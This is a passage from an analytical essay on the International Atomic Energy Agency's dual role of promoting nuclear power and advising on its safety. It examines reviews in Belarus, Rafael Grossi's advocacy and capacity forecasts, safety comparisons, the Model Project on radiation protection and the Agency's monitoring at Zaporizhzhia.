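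Mikhail Chudakov, then head of the Department of Nuclear Energy and a former manager at Rosatom, which was building the plant, announced the review's results in Belarus. He also visited the site and said he was "sure" that Belarus would operate the plant "reliably and safely", Belarusian NPP reported. Under the Agency's own guidelines, a review does not justify such an assurance, and this one had just found gaps in the rules for supervising the reactor.

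The contrast between the two countries suggests that a review helps most where the government already wants a strong regulator. The Agency used the same method in both and found faults in both. The UAE had much more money to hire experienced foreign staff, so the difference in results is weak evidence of the quality of the advice.

### The site near the Lithuanian border

The Belarusian plant is at Astravets, close to Lithuania, which strongly opposed it. Lithuania's best-known complaint about the Agency concerns a Site and External Events Design (SEED) review mission in January 2017. SEED missions examine whether a plant's site and design are suited to hazards such as earthquakes and floods.

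The head of Lithuania's nuclear regulator said the mission to Belarus covered only one or two of the six modules in a full review, according to The Lithuania Tribune's *Belarus’ rhetoric after IAEA visit to N-plant site worries Lithuania*. The experts compared the plant's design with conditions at the site but did not examine how Belarus had chosen the site. In the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Selective application of nuclear safety standards by Belarus is not acceptable*, foreign minister Linas Linkevičius warned that Belarus would publicise the favourable findings and mislead people at home and abroad.

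He was at least partly right. The experts concluded that Belarus had taken "appropriate steps" on site safety, and the Belarusian energy ministry published their report. The state news agency then went beyond the experts' conclusion, saying that Belarus had properly analysed every aspect of safety when it selected the location, according to The Lithuania Tribune's *IAEA didn’t assess site selection for Astravyets N-plant in Belarus*.

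It was reasonable to question the choice of site. According to Lithuania's *Statement by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs on Astravets Nuclear Power Plant*, Belarusian scientists had compared 28 possible sites in 1993 and reported that Astravets was unsuitable. The members of the Espoo Convention, a treaty on cross-border environmental harm, later found that Belarus had failed to justify its choice, the ministry said in *Lithuania calls on International Atomic Energy Agency to take action*. Lithuania was not neutral, since it was drafting a law to keep the plant's electricity out of its market. Belarus told Nuclear Engineering International in 2017 that it had taken the steps the treaty required before it decided to build. It also cited its close cooperation with the IAEA as a sign of its commitment to safety.

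Juan Carlos Lentijo, the head of the Agency's safety department, answered Lithuania's complaint during a visit there. He said the mission had not reviewed the choice of site because Belarus had not asked it to, and that the Agency had no way to push a country to request more, according to The Lithuania Tribune's *IAEA official*. The Agency's promotional role therefore does not explain the gap well, because Belarus limited the review and the official who defended that limit worked on safety. Lentijo's statement also corrected the impression that Belarus had given, although an explicit warning in the report's conclusions would have been harder to ignore.

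### Does the process slow unready programmes?

The best argument for the Agency's help is that it makes governments consider costs and duties that a reactor vendor might not mention. An Agency official told Nuclear Engineering International that a successful project is "not just about signing a contract" and requires a country to understand its commitments. The Phase 1 study must compare nuclear power with other energy sources, and it may recommend against building. Reviewers also don't accept laws alone as proof of progress. The IAEA points out that a law can give a regulator its duties but cannot ensure that the regulator is prepared to carry them out.

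The reviews have found serious gaps. Most countries preparing for a contract had no comprehensive nuclear law, and many had not yet given their regulator enough independence, staff or money. The Agency would be unlikely to have published these findings if it had wanted only to reassure buyers and lenders. Their publication fits Biber's theory, which gives little reason to expect promotion to weaken the Agency's advice on preventing accidents.

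A sceptic can reply that the Agency gives much better advice on how to build a nuclear plant than on whether to build one. The Milestones guide belongs to a series meant to "further the use of nuclear technologies". The ten-year study lists weak political support and public opinion among the things that can "inhibit progress", although a parliament or a public might have good reasons to say no. It also found that in several countries the building project had moved ahead of the laws and institutions needed to support it. The Agency described the consequences as risks to the project, delays and extra costs. That passage does not mention accidents, though safety is the main reason to have a regulator in place before construction starts.

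The fact that some programmes stopped after reviews is weak evidence that the reviews stopped them. Viet Nam hosted missions in 2009, 2012 and 2014, cancelled its first two plants in 2016, largely because of their cost, and revived them in 2024. The ten-year study attributes stalled projects to changes of government, new forecasts of electricity demand, lack of finance, public opposition and small grids. A review could reveal some of these problems earlier. But neither the study nor the Emirati and Belarusian cases show a government abandoning its plans because reviewers found its safety arrangements inadequate.

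Timing limits what the reviews can do. Uzbekistan had a Phase 2 review in 2021, but the follow-up began only on 22 June 2026, according to Interfax's *IAEA mission begins assessing development of Uzbekistan's nuclear infrastructure* (2026). That gap of about five years is twice the longest interval the Agency recommends. In the same month Grossi, the Agency's head, attended the first-concrete ceremony for the country's nuclear plant, Nuclear Engineering International reported. He was thus celebrating the start of construction at about the time the Agency's experts were checking whether Uzbekistan had acted on advice about preparing for it. His presence suggested approval, even if the experts were entirely candid.

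The Agency has a better chance to influence the decision itself in El Salvador. Dalton (2026) reported in *IAEA Completes First INIR Mission In Central America* that a team visited from 11 to 18 May 2026, the first such mission in the region, and found notable progress towards an informed decision on nuclear power. The government was still only considering nuclear energy, as a complement to its renewable sources, so it could act on a warning before signing a contract.

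## How far does the IAEA now campaign for nuclear power?

El Salvador had asked for the Agency's advice, but Rafael Grossi, the Director General since December 2019, also makes the case for nuclear power to governments, banks and climate negotiators who have not asked for it. Agency officials argued for nuclear power before he took office, but he does so in more places and in stronger terms.

### From the climate talks to the World Bank

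Grossi's first trip in office was to Madrid for COP25, the 2019 UN climate conference. He said there that the move to clean energy needed more nuclear power (Dalton, 2019, *Rafael Grossi / ‘Nuclear And Renewables Are Not In Competition With Each Other’*). According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA's presence is expanding, says Grossi*, he told an industry forum in 2021 that people had warned him the Madrid conference did not want to hear from him. He called such meetings a former "exclusion zone" for the nuclear sector and spoke of "a change in approach" from a past that was perhaps "a bit more subdued".

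Grossi's predecessor, Yukiya Amano, had increased the Agency's help to countries considering nuclear power and changed its motto to "Atoms for Peace and Development". The Agency also openly advocated nuclear power before Grossi took over. When it released its 2019 projections about three months earlier, Mikhail Chudakov, the head of its nuclear energy department, said that without "a significant increase in the deployment of nuclear power" the world would struggle to limit climate change, Daily Energy Insider reported. Such advocacy is roughly what one expects from someone in his position, but it is more awkward from a Director General, who is also in charge of the safety department.

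The Agency launched Atoms4NetZero at the 2022 climate conference in Egypt. The programme models how nuclear power could help a country reach net-zero emissions. At the next year's conference in Dubai, France led a group of 20 countries that pledged to triple nuclear capacity between 2020 and 2050, Power Technology reported. Governments also included nuclear power for the first time in the Global Stocktake, a formal review of progress on climate change. In March 2024 Grossi and Belgium's prime minister, Alexander De Croo, chaired a Nuclear Energy Summit in Brussels, where some thirty countries backed new reactors, longer operation of old ones and easier financing. France was to host the next summit in Paris in March 2026.

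Grossi also signed an agreement on finance with the World Bank in June 2025. The Bank had last lent money for a nuclear plant in 1959. Grossi had urged it to resume such lending, and its board dropped the ban on it that same month. Under the agreement, the Agency teaches the Bank's staff about nuclear safety, safeguards and energy planning. They also work together on extending the lives of existing reactors and on small modular reactors, which produce up to 300 megawatts each.

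Grossi told the 2021 forum that "we are not selling anything". He compared the Agency to a consultant for countries considering nuclear power, and said the "clearly promotional" role belonged to the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. The comparison fits the Agency's technical help. A government that asks for a study of its electricity grid can ignore the findings, which may be that it should not build. Atoms4NetZero is fairly close to a consultant's work, because governments choose whether to use the models, though the result can be guessed from the programme's name. The World Bank agreement combines training with encouragement to lend. The Brussels summit was campaigning, since its purpose was to win commitments to more nuclear power.

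### Tripling by 2060

On 23 October 2026 Grossi told the UN General Assembly that the use of nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, according to ABC News' *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says* (2026). The figure comes from the Agency's annual projections, which consist of a low case and a high case.

Hunt (2026) described the latest edition in *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*. The world had 377 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity at the end of 2025, and one large reactor produces roughly 1 GW. By 2060, capacity grows to 1,284 GW in the high case, or 3.4 times as much, and to 696 GW in the low case, which is less than double. Grossi's statement is accurate because he said "could", but listeners can easily miss that qualification. Hunt, writing for an industry news service, reported that capacity was "now forecast to more than triple".

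Grossi also told the Assembly that reactors had produced 10 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025. Less than six weeks earlier, the Agency had put the share at 8.4 per cent. It had fallen from 8.7 per cent in 2024 because total generation grew faster than nuclear generation. In 1987 the share was about 16 per cent, according to *El desarrollo de la energía nucleoeléctrica*, an article by Char and Csik for the Agency's thirtieth anniversary.

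Even the low case is ambitious. The experts who prepare it assume that current trends continue and that laws and policies change little, yet it includes 521 GW of new reactors by 2060, or about 15 GW a year. The high case requires 29 GW a year. The reactors under construction at the end of 2024 totalled 64 GW, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections*. Finishing them all over seven years would add about 9 GW a year.

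The experts also build governments' stated intentions into the high case, so the Agency's campaigning can affect its own forecasts. If Grossi persuades a minister to announce a target, that target may raise the next high case, which he can then quote to other ministers. His lobbying of the World Bank may have had a similar effect. He had pressed it to take a renewed interest in nuclear power, and the 2026 edition cites that change among the reasons for its higher figures.

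### Fifty years of forecasts

Forecasts are a better test of bias than speeches because readers can eventually compare them with what was built. In the mid-1970s the Agency expected several thousand gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, about ten times the actual figure. Other forecasters were also far off. In 1975 the IAEA's *Bulletin* collected forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980, which rose from 40 GW in 1962 to 151 GW in 1971, then fell to 102 GW in 1974. Actual capacity in 1980 was about 52 GW, so the oldest forecast was the closest.

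A 1989 chart in the IAEA's *Bulletin* shows the Agency's low estimates from 1980, 1982, 1984, 1986 and 1987, each below the one before. An unbiased forecaster should revise upwards about as often as downwards, so four cuts in a row suggest that the staff were slow to accept bad news. They had also faced real surprises, as electricity demand in industrial countries grew more slowly than before and utilities cancelled or delayed plants.

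The Agency's low estimates were still too high in the early 1990s. *Development of nuclear power plants* gives its low estimate for 2010 as 456 GW, up from 327 GW when the estimate was made. Actual capacity in 2010 was about 375 GW, so it had grown by less than half as much as the low estimate implied.

The table shows some later projections, in gigawatts:

| Edition | Year projected | Low case | High case |
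|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2030 | 473 | 748 |
| 2010 | 2030 | 546 | 803 |
| 2017 | 2030 | 345 | 554 |
| 2020 | 2050 | 363 | 715 |
| 2021 | 2050 | 392 | 792 |
| 2025 | 2050 | 561 | 992 |
| 2026 | 2050 | 641 | 1,045 |

It is too early to check the 2050 figures, but 2030 is close enough to judge the figures for that year. The world has 377 GW of nuclear capacity in operation and about 20 GW in reactors that have suspended operation. If all the suspended reactors restarted, every reactor now under construction came online by 2030, and no plant closed, capacity that year would be about 460 GW, still below the low cases from 2008 and 2010.

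The Agency defended its record in 2023 by noting that nuclear power had "remained within the range" of earlier projections over the previous decade, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA annual projections for nuclear increase*. Staying within the range is easy when the high case is about twice the low one, and outcomes can do so for years while always falling near the bottom.

The Agency's mandate does not explain the pattern well, since the Statute stayed the same while the projections went down and then up. After the Fukushima accident the staff repeatedly lowered them. Daily Energy Insider reported that the 2017 edition cut both cases for 2030 by 45 GW, which an agency campaigning for nuclear power would be unlikely to do. Nuclear News' *IAEA boosts projections for nuclear power's potential growth* (2021) reported the first increase since the accident, and the staff have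 raised the projections every year since. Between the 2020 and 2026 editions the low case for 2050 rose by 77 per cent, although the world's nuclear capacity hardly changed.

The increases began under Grossi, but other forecasters also became more optimistic in the same years. One was the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that covers all fuels. According to World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*, the IEA's scenario for reaching net zero emissions by 2050 put nuclear capacity in 2050 at 812 GW in the 2021 version and 1,079 GW in the 2025 version.

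The IEA's other scenarios are closer to ordinary forecasts. It expects 728 GW in 2050 if governments keep only to the policies already in place, and 784 GW if they also carry out policies they have proposed. These figures include the electricity that plants use themselves, so they must be reduced by about 5 per cent, to roughly 690 and 750 GW, for comparison with the Agency's. Both are then above the Agency's low case of 641 GW and well below its high case of 1,045 GW. The Agency is more cautious than the industry, since its low case for 2040 is 28 per cent below the main scenario of the World Nuclear Association, which rests on similar assumptions.

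Bodies with no nuclear mandate have also made large forecasting errors, sometimes in the other direction. In 2000 the IEA predicted 323 GW of nuclear capacity for 2020, which was 22 per cent too low. The US Energy Information Administration, which compiles statistics on all fuels, predicted about 343 GW for 2020 in its 2001 report, 359 GW in 2002 and nearly 382 GW in 2003, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A much better outlook*. The World Nuclear Association counted 398 GW worldwide in 2020. It says its own 2000 forecast was within 1 per cent of that figure, though it chose a favourable example.

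Forecasters seem to have been influenced by the mood of their time. They expected too much nuclear power in the 1970s, and the IEA and the American statisticians expected too little around 2000. The Agency's worst errors were overestimates, as one might expect given its mandate to promote nuclear energy, but everyone else was overestimating at the time too. The way Grossi uses the forecasts is better evidence that the Agency promotes nuclear power than the forecasts themselves.

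### "Safer than every other option"

In the October speech, Grossi also said that nuclear energy was on a par with solar power and "safer than every other option". He had been more careful at the Agency's 2023 General Conference, where he called it "safer than almost any other source of energy", according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi stresses positive role of nuclear at IAEA General Conference*. In another speech, summarised in the IAEA's *Director General Grossi*, he cited research that ranked nuclear power alongside wind and solar in deaths per unit of energy.

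The best-known figures of this kind come from Our World in Data, a research website based in Oxford. Its estimates of deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity (a billion kilowatt-hours) are about 25 for coal, 2.8 for gas, 1.3 for hydropower, 0.04 for wind, 0.03 for nuclear and 0.02 for solar. These figures support Grossi's claim, apart from a trivial difference between nuclear and solar.

The death rate for nuclear power depends heavily on how many deaths one attributes to Chernobyl. Our World in Data divides the deaths from the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents by the roughly 97,000 terawatt-hours that reactors generated by 2021. It counts 2,314 deaths for Fukushima, nearly all of them from the stress of the evacuation. It counts 433 for Chernobyl, made up of about 50 workers and up to 385 people who died of thyroid cancer. It leaves out the thousands of other cancer deaths that the Agency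 and the WHO have projected.

The next table repeats the calculation with the higher Chernobyl estimates, keeping the Fukushima deaths and the electricity output the same.

| Chernobyl deaths | Who is counted | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 433 | Workers and thyroid cancer patients | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | The three most exposed groups | 0.07 |
| 9,000 | All contaminated areas of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine | 0.12 |
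| 16,000 | Most of Europe | 0.19 |
| 60,000 | The world, at the highest risk factor | 0.64 |

If Chernobyl's death toll is taken as 4,000, the figure the Agency publicised in 2005, nuclear power has caused about three times as many deaths per unit of electricity as solar and somewhat more than wind. If the toll is taken as 60,000, nuclear power would still be about four times safer than gas and nearly forty times safer than coal. Nuclear power is therefore safer than fossil fuels on either estimate, but its ranking against wind and solar is uncertain.

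The low count is defensible, since UNSCEAR also declines to predict deaths from very small doses. But most of the deaths attributed to coal and gas come from air pollution, and researchers estimate those in much the same way, by multiplying a small risk by a very large population. Including the projected pollution deaths while leaving out the projected radiation deaths therefore favors nuclear power.

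Other uncertainties favour nuclear power. Chernobyl's reactor design was unusually dangerous, so the historical average probably overstates the risk from a new reactor. Many of the evacuation deaths at Fukushima might have been avoidable. The rates for wind and solar are based on small numbers of accidents, so the difference between 0.02 and 0.04 means little. A single accident can also change a ranking. The collapse of the Banqiao dam in China in 1975 caused most of the hydropower deaths, and without it hydropower would be about as safe as wind. Few specialists would have objected if Grossi had said that nuclear power is far safer than fossil fuels and roughly comparable with wind and solar.

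### Does campaigning cost the Agency its credibility?

Opponents of nuclear power say that a body that campaigns for the technology cannot also be trusted to judge its dangers. Greenpeace activists blocked roads to the Brussels summit in 2024. Supporters of nuclear power can accept this argument too. Once a Director General has said publicly that reactors are safer than everything else, a finding of serious harm embarrasses the Agency as well as the industry. In the terms of the earlier worked example, each such speech makes a false alarm more damaging to the Agency, which is then more likely to stay silent about an uncertain hazard.

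The public tends to overestimate the Agency's authority. In 2024 Power Technology reported that the Agency had "cleared" Japan's Mihama plant to run for 60 years, although only the Japanese regulator could give that approval. People who think the Agency licenses reactors will be more troubled that its head promotes them.

It is hard to say how much trust the Agency has lost by campaigning. Governments still invite its reviewers, and it still keeps monitors at the Zaporizhzhia plant. But governments may value its expertise, aid or approval while their citizens distrust what it says about radiation. The critics mainly fear that people would not believe reassuring news from the Agency in the next major accident.

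Grossi defended the Agency's promotion of nuclear power at the 2021 forum by saying that the mandate in Article II was clear, and that countries come to the Agency for options and evaluations, which they are entitled to because they pay their contributions. The Article II duty to "enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy can easily cover speeches and summits, but it does not require the Director General to round up nuclear power's share of electricity or to claim that nuclear power is safer than wind.

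The second point is weaker, because many members ask for technical help but far fewer have asked for a campaign. The 20 countries behind the Dubai pledge were only about a ninth of the Agency's membership. The Group of 77 wants more promotional work, but mainly as aid, little of which goes to nuclear power. Austria, which hosts the Agency, bans nuclear power in its constitution, yet its dues help pay for a Director General who calls nuclear power the safest option.

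### The campaign for Secretary-General

In 2026 Grossi was also running for UN Secretary-General with the backing of Javier Milei's government in Argentina, according to El Litoral's *Nueva votación para la ONU* (2026). A candidate needs nine of the fifteen votes in the Security Council and no veto from its five permanent members. All five operate nuclear power plants, so praise for the technology was unlikely to offend them. Grossi's advocacy began in his first days at the Agency, so the candidacy cannot have caused it. But his candidacy does make his 2026 speeches harder to interpret, because he was addressing the Assembly both as the head of a technical agency and as a candidate for Secretary-General.

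If the speeches were meant to win votes, they had little success. In a secret straw poll in September, five members of the Council supported him and eight opposed him. In the tenth poll, on 30 November, seven supported him and eight opposed him, including three permanent members, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). By 4 December the Council had still not chosen anyone, and most diplomats were focusing on two other candidates, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica and Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates.

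## Does promotion help the IAEA's safety work?

Defenders of the dual mandate can concede that campaigning somewhat reduces trust in the Agency and still argue that its promotional work makes the world safer.

The Agency has little power to compel governments to act on safety, so it needs to offer them something they want. Many members have no reactor and little interest in safety treaties, but they want radiotherapy machines, better crops and trained engineers. Aid gives them a reason to join, to attend the meetings where members agree on norms, and to accept the Agency's standards in any project it assists.

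The Agency can also make its aid conditional on safety improvements. A health ministry that has ignored a recommendation for years may act on it if it otherwise won't receive a machine for treating cancer. Agency staff who help operators run their equipment learn how it fails, and may hear of problems before the public does. Finally, governments may admit an organization they consider friendly to nuclear power when they would refuse a critical one.

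They may also take its warnings more seriously. Hibbs recalls a delegate from an East African state at a 2006 IAEA seminar for countries newly interested in nuclear power. The delegate expected the country to have a plant in ten years before the meeting, and in thirty years after it. This is only one anecdote, but a campaigner against nuclear power would probably not have had the same effect.

### The Model Project

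Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat tumours, and factories use them to inspect welds, but careless handling can kill. By the early 1990s the Agency had spent years training people to use radiation safely and sending advisers to the countries it aided. In 1993 it surveyed those countries and found that at least 52 lacked an adequate system of radiation protection.

Its advisers had already visited most of the 52. In a 1999 article for the IAEA's *Bulletin*, Paulo Barretto, who directed one of the Agency's aid divisions, concluded that governments were not following the advice and that more of the same help would not motivate them. He contrasted this failure with the $54 million the Agency spent on radiation protection from 1989 to 1998, though much of that spending came after the survey. At the earlier rate of about $3.5 million a year, the Agency had spent roughly $17.5 million by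 the end of 1993. Even so, the survey is strong evidence that aid without conditions does not produce good safety practice.

The Agency responded with the Model Project on Upgrading Radiation Protection Infrastructure. It had planned to help five or six countries a year from 1994, but took on all 52 because of the survey. *A Proactive Approach for Improving Radiation Safety*, by Mrabit, O'Donnell and Nogueira de Oliveira, is an insider account of the method. Each government had to approve a work plan that set tasks and dates for itself and the Agency. The first milestones were a law, a regulator with power to license and inspect, and an inventory of the country's radiation sources. Later milestones covered the protection of workers, patients and the public, and preparation for emergencies. The Agency supplied model laws that countries could adapt, and review teams visited 50 of the countries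 between 1999 and 2003.

The project's "Conditions for Assistance" provided the inducement. The IAEA would approve the purchase of radiation sources only for a country that had shown an adequate level of safety for the technology it wanted. The Statute's drafters had intended a similar bargain for uranium, but this one applied mostly to hospital and industrial equipment.

The number of participating countries rose from 52 to 91 by September 2004, partly because governments saw their neighbours benefit. The project cost $43.3 million over ten years, or less than half a million dollars per country.

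The table shows how many countries had met the essential requirements for both a regulatory system and the protection of workers by 2004. The numbers of countries taking part are calculated from the Agency's percentages.

| Region | Countries taking part | Met the essential requirements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 24 | 15 | 63% |
| Europe | 19 | 13 | 68% |
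| Latin America | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| All regions | 87 | 48 | 55% |

More countries passed laws than set up the means to enforce them. More than 80 per cent had passed or nearly passed suitable legislation, but only 65 per cent had an independent regulator with proper powers, and little more than half had a working system of inspection. Most still had much to do to protect patients and the public and to prepare for emergencies. The Agency had allowed five years for the whole programme, but the first milestone took countries six years on average. Mrabit and colleagues call the level of achievement "much lower than originally expected" and blame slow parliaments, tight budgets and the loss of trained staff, among other things.

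The Agency's early reports also somewhat overstated progress. Barretto wrote in 1999 that about 70 per cent of participants had reached the first milestone, which required a national regulator, but the regional figures in the same article imply that only about 55 per cent had one. Jamaica, one of the 52 participants, passed its nuclear safety law only in 2015, a decade after the project ended.

Still, 48 countries with a basic system is a considerable improvement on what years of advice had achieved. The condition on aid cannot be given all the credit, because the Agency also doubled its yearly spending on radiation protection, set deadlines and helped to draft the laws at the same time.

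### Did the Agency ever withhold aid?

Neither Barretto nor Mrabit and colleagues name a country whose request the Agency refused. The best evidence that the condition had some force is indirect. In a 2006 review of the project, the IAEA said its staff had begun training and monitoring for workers before the laws were ready, so that they could deliver some technologies quickly "once legislative and regulatory issues were resolved". Some deliveries must have waited, though the review doesn't give a number.

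Governments were nervous about strict enforcement. In March 1999 the Board discussed a recommendation from outside experts that only states with adequate systems should receive radiation sources. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear, Radiation and Waste Safety* (2000), the Board's chairman reported that the staff had been urged to be cautious because of "enforcement difficulties". Refusal would have been awkward because withholding a radiotherapy machine deprives cancer patients of treatment when their parliament is slow to act. A government with enough money could also buy the machine from a manufacturer, as earlier governments had bought uranium directly from suppliers.

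The Agency kept the rule, and a later IAEA presentation lists a national safety system as a "prerequisite for supply of sources". It also kept finding countries that needed help. The IAEA reported that 72 countries in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean took part in successor projects in 2024. Through these projects, it said, two African countries set up a regulator and three adopted new regulations. Conditional aid seems to work, but slowly, and outsiders cannot tell how strictly the Agency applies the condition.

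### What the Agency's staff see at Zaporizhzhia

The Zaporizhzhia plant in occupied Ukraine is an example of what the IAEA can achieve through access when it has almost nothing to withhold as leverage. The Agency has kept staff there since 1 September 2022. All six reactors are shut down, but their fuel still needs cooling by pumps that run on electricity.

The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) describes what the team saw in the summer of 2025. Its members routinely entered the control rooms, reactor halls and fuel stores, and watched tests of the emergency diesel generators. They reported that maintenance was less thorough than normal and that the plant depended on one of its ten external power lines. On 12 July they heard roughly 1,000 rounds of small-arms fire, some of it from inside the perimeter, and the next day they found casings around two reactors.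 They also reported Russian troops and armoured vehicles at the plant.

These reports were better because the Agency had staff on both sides of the front. When the plant lost all external power on 4 July, Ukraine's regulator said the line had gone down during an air raid alarm, while substation staff were sheltering. Four weeks later an Agency team visited the substation and learned that debris from an intercepted drone had triggered the substation's protection system.

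The plant's managers refused the team access to several places. Armed troops kept the team out of the western part of every turbine hall, and it had not seen the central spare-parts warehouse since July 2024. After a reported drone attack on the plant's training centre, the team asked to inspect the damage but could not. Security officers sometimes stopped workers from speaking openly. The Agency published these refusals and explained how they limited its findings. For example, it could not confirm that there were no heavy weapons at the plant.

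It is harder to establish whether the team's presence has made an accident less likely. Ukrinform's *IAEA's report highlights Russia's military presence at Zaporizhzhia NPP* quotes an Agency report that called it "instrumental" in reducing the risk, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The best evidence is the repair of power lines. The plant has lost all external power at least twelve times, by the IAEA's count. In September 2026 Russia and Ukraine agreed to a ceasefire that allowed workers to restore the supply, and Grossi thanked both for cooperating with the Agency, according to Sputnik's *Grossi Thanks Russia, Ukraine for Ceasefire to Repair ZNPP Power Supply* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was citing the Agency. The Agency could hardly have helped as an intermediary if either side had regarded it as an enemy.

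### Did good relations with Rosatom make the Agency too cautious?

Alexander Nikitin of Bellona told Digges that the Agency had practised "practical non-intervention" while Russian troops attacked and seized Ukrainian nuclear sites. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *IAEA at the Zaporizhzhya NPP* described the Agency as on a "leash" of Russian propaganda. It cited the closed turbine halls and a warning from Petro Kotin, then head of Ukraine's nuclear power company, that the equipment was nearing a critical condition. NikVesti's *The IAEA owns the situation at the ZNPP despite limited access* reports that an interviewer suggested to Grossi that the team was being shown a Potemkin village. Grossi replied that this went too far and that he publicly acknowledged his access was incomplete.

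Grossi does deal directly with Rosatom, which runs the plant under Russian occupation. On 6 June 2025 he met its head, Alexey Likhachev, in Kaliningrad to discuss the plant's safety and the safe rotation of IAEA staff. He had met President Volodymyr Zelenskyy in Kyiv three days earlier.

The Agency is cautious about assigning blame in its reports. The 2025 report refers repeatedly to "military activity" without saying whose, and says that the plant, rather than Russia, limited the team's access. Sometimes the team could not tell who was responsible. After drones reportedly struck near the cooling pond that June, for example, it could not get close enough to examine the debris.

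The same report is much blunter about danger. It calls the situation "precarious" and finds that six of the Agency's seven basic conditions for nuclear safety in wartime were wholly or partly compromised. An agency that put the industry's image first would have softened these findings, which are bad publicity for nuclear power. Russia's opponents also do not treat the Agency's reports as propaganda. In March 2026 the UK Government relied on them when it told the Board that Russian attacks on the grid were the main cause of the worsening danger (*Nuclear safety, security and safeguards in Ukraine*, 2026).

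The need for consent explains this pattern better than promotion does, because either army could end the mission. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported that in August 2026 Likhachev accused Kyiv of blocking a visit by Grossi and a rotation of the Agency's experts. Russia's foreign ministry later said Ukraine had declined to guarantee Grossi's safety if he entered through Russian territory, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. These are Russian claims, but they show how easily a dispute over a route can interrupt the work.

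### Advocacy or aid?

The Agency's reputation for friendliness to the nuclear industry may have helped it get into the Zaporizhzhia plant, since Russia and Ukraine both depend on nuclear power and want the Agency's goodwill. In July 2025 Grossi signed an agreement with Ukraine's energy ministry that covers completing two reactors and mining uranium. But the Agency had other advantages, because both countries are members and Ukraine's safeguards agreement already provided for inspections of the plant's nuclear material.

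Monitors can also enter a war zone without promoting anything. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe monitored the front in eastern Ukraine from 2014 with Russia's consent. That mission ended in 2022 when Russia refused to extend it, so neutrality alone does not guarantee lasting access. Still, it is hard to see how speeches about tripling nuclear capacity helped the IAEA reach Zaporizhzhia. A neutral body might have got there too, though an openly anti-nuclear one probably would not have.

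Conditional aid depends even less on advocacy. The Model Project gave countries a reason to regulate radiation because they wanted medical and industrial equipment. Nuclear power still receives only about 5 per cent of the aid programme. Ana María Cetto, who ran the aid department in 2006, thought the Agency had improved by pushing technology less. She told the IAEA's *Bulletin* that in the Agency's first forty years "we held all the technology and we made all the decisions". Countries now had to show they could use the technology safely before they asked for it.

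A separate safety body could use the same inducement if it had its own aid budget, or if the aid-giver agreed to respect its verdicts. The second arrangement would resemble the present one, in which the safety and aid departments work together, but the aid-giver could more easily ignore an inconvenient verdict from another organisation. A safety body could also rely on outside pressure. Hibbs notes that Western governments whose companies sell reactors routinely urge newcomer states to host IAEA reviews, and that a government that refuses may look as if it has something to hide.

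Working with operators produces useful knowledge. The Agency built its safety profile of each Model Project country partly from the travel reports of staff on aid missions. A body concerned only with safety could hire engineers from the industry, as national regulators do, but it would have fewer such visits to learn from. But friendly relations do not reliably bring early warning. The Soviet Union had helped found the Agency and still kept silent for two days after Chernobyl.

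Membership would be the hardest advantage of promotion to replace, because most countries join the Agency for aid. But a few states gave up future aid on principle when the Board decided in 1979 that recipients must give assurances that their projects were peaceful. Joining also commits a country to little on safety beyond the projects the Agency assists. Still, a safety body with nothing else to offer would probably struggle to attract the poorer countries where the 1993 survey found the weakest regulators.

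## Should promotion and safety be separated?

The Agency combines promotion with safety, but its members have agreed to separate them at home. Article 8(2) of the Convention on Nuclear Safety obliges each party to ensure an "effective separation" between its nuclear regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy (IFRC 2020). The Agency's own standards also call for regulators that are independent in their safety decisions, and its review teams check for this when a government invites them. Canada's 2009 review was reportedly close to a clause-by-clause audit, according to *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog* (Findlay 2012).

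### Does the rule apply to the Agency?

A defender of the Agency can answer that the Convention's separation requirement applies to regulatory bodies, which it defines as those with legal authority "to grant licences" (text published by NTI, an American non-proliferation group). The Agency does not license reactors, so it has no licensing decisions that promotion could corrupt.

Findlay goes further and argues that the feared conflict of interest has not arisen. He partly credits the separation between the Agency's departments, which most people criticise as inefficient. He also notes that diplomats, not reactor vendors, run the Agency. It was so distant from the industry that its head did not invite the plant operators' world association to observe the committee that drafts nuclear safety standards until after Fukushima. Findlay quotes David Fischer, who wrote that the staff had not softened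 their approach to safety out of concern for the industry, but Fischer was vouching for former colleagues.

Findlay was also describing an Agency that promoted nuclear energy less openly than it does now. He cites Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, who said in 2009 that he never preached on behalf of nuclear energy. The departments are still separate, but Grossi, who oversees both, campaigns openly. He has described the Agency as standing at a crossroads of the "normative, promotional, standards-setting" and other roles, World Nuclear News reported.

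CounterPunch's *The IAEA Cannot Both Police Proliferation and Promote Nuclear Power* (2024) objects that the Agency warns about Ukraine's reactors and Iran's intentions while promoting the technology that creates both risks. A stronger objection is that the reason for Article 8(2) of the Convention on Nuclear Safety applies to the Agency even though it does not license reactors. Governments separate promotion from regulation so that nobody with a stake in nuclear power decides how dangerous it is. The Agency writes safety standards that many regulators adopt, and it tells the public about the effects of accidents. It also has some regulatory power, since its Statute lets it approve the design of a reactor it assists, partly on safety grounds.

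The defence that the Agency is not a regulator is legally correct, and it holds for most of the Agency's work. It would fail if members adopted the longer-term reform that Findlay himself recommends, making the safety standards mandatory and letting the Agency monitor compliance. The Agency would then be much closer to a regulator, and it would be hard to justify exempting it from the rule it applies to others, that regulators should be separate from promoters.

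### What happened when others separated the two jobs

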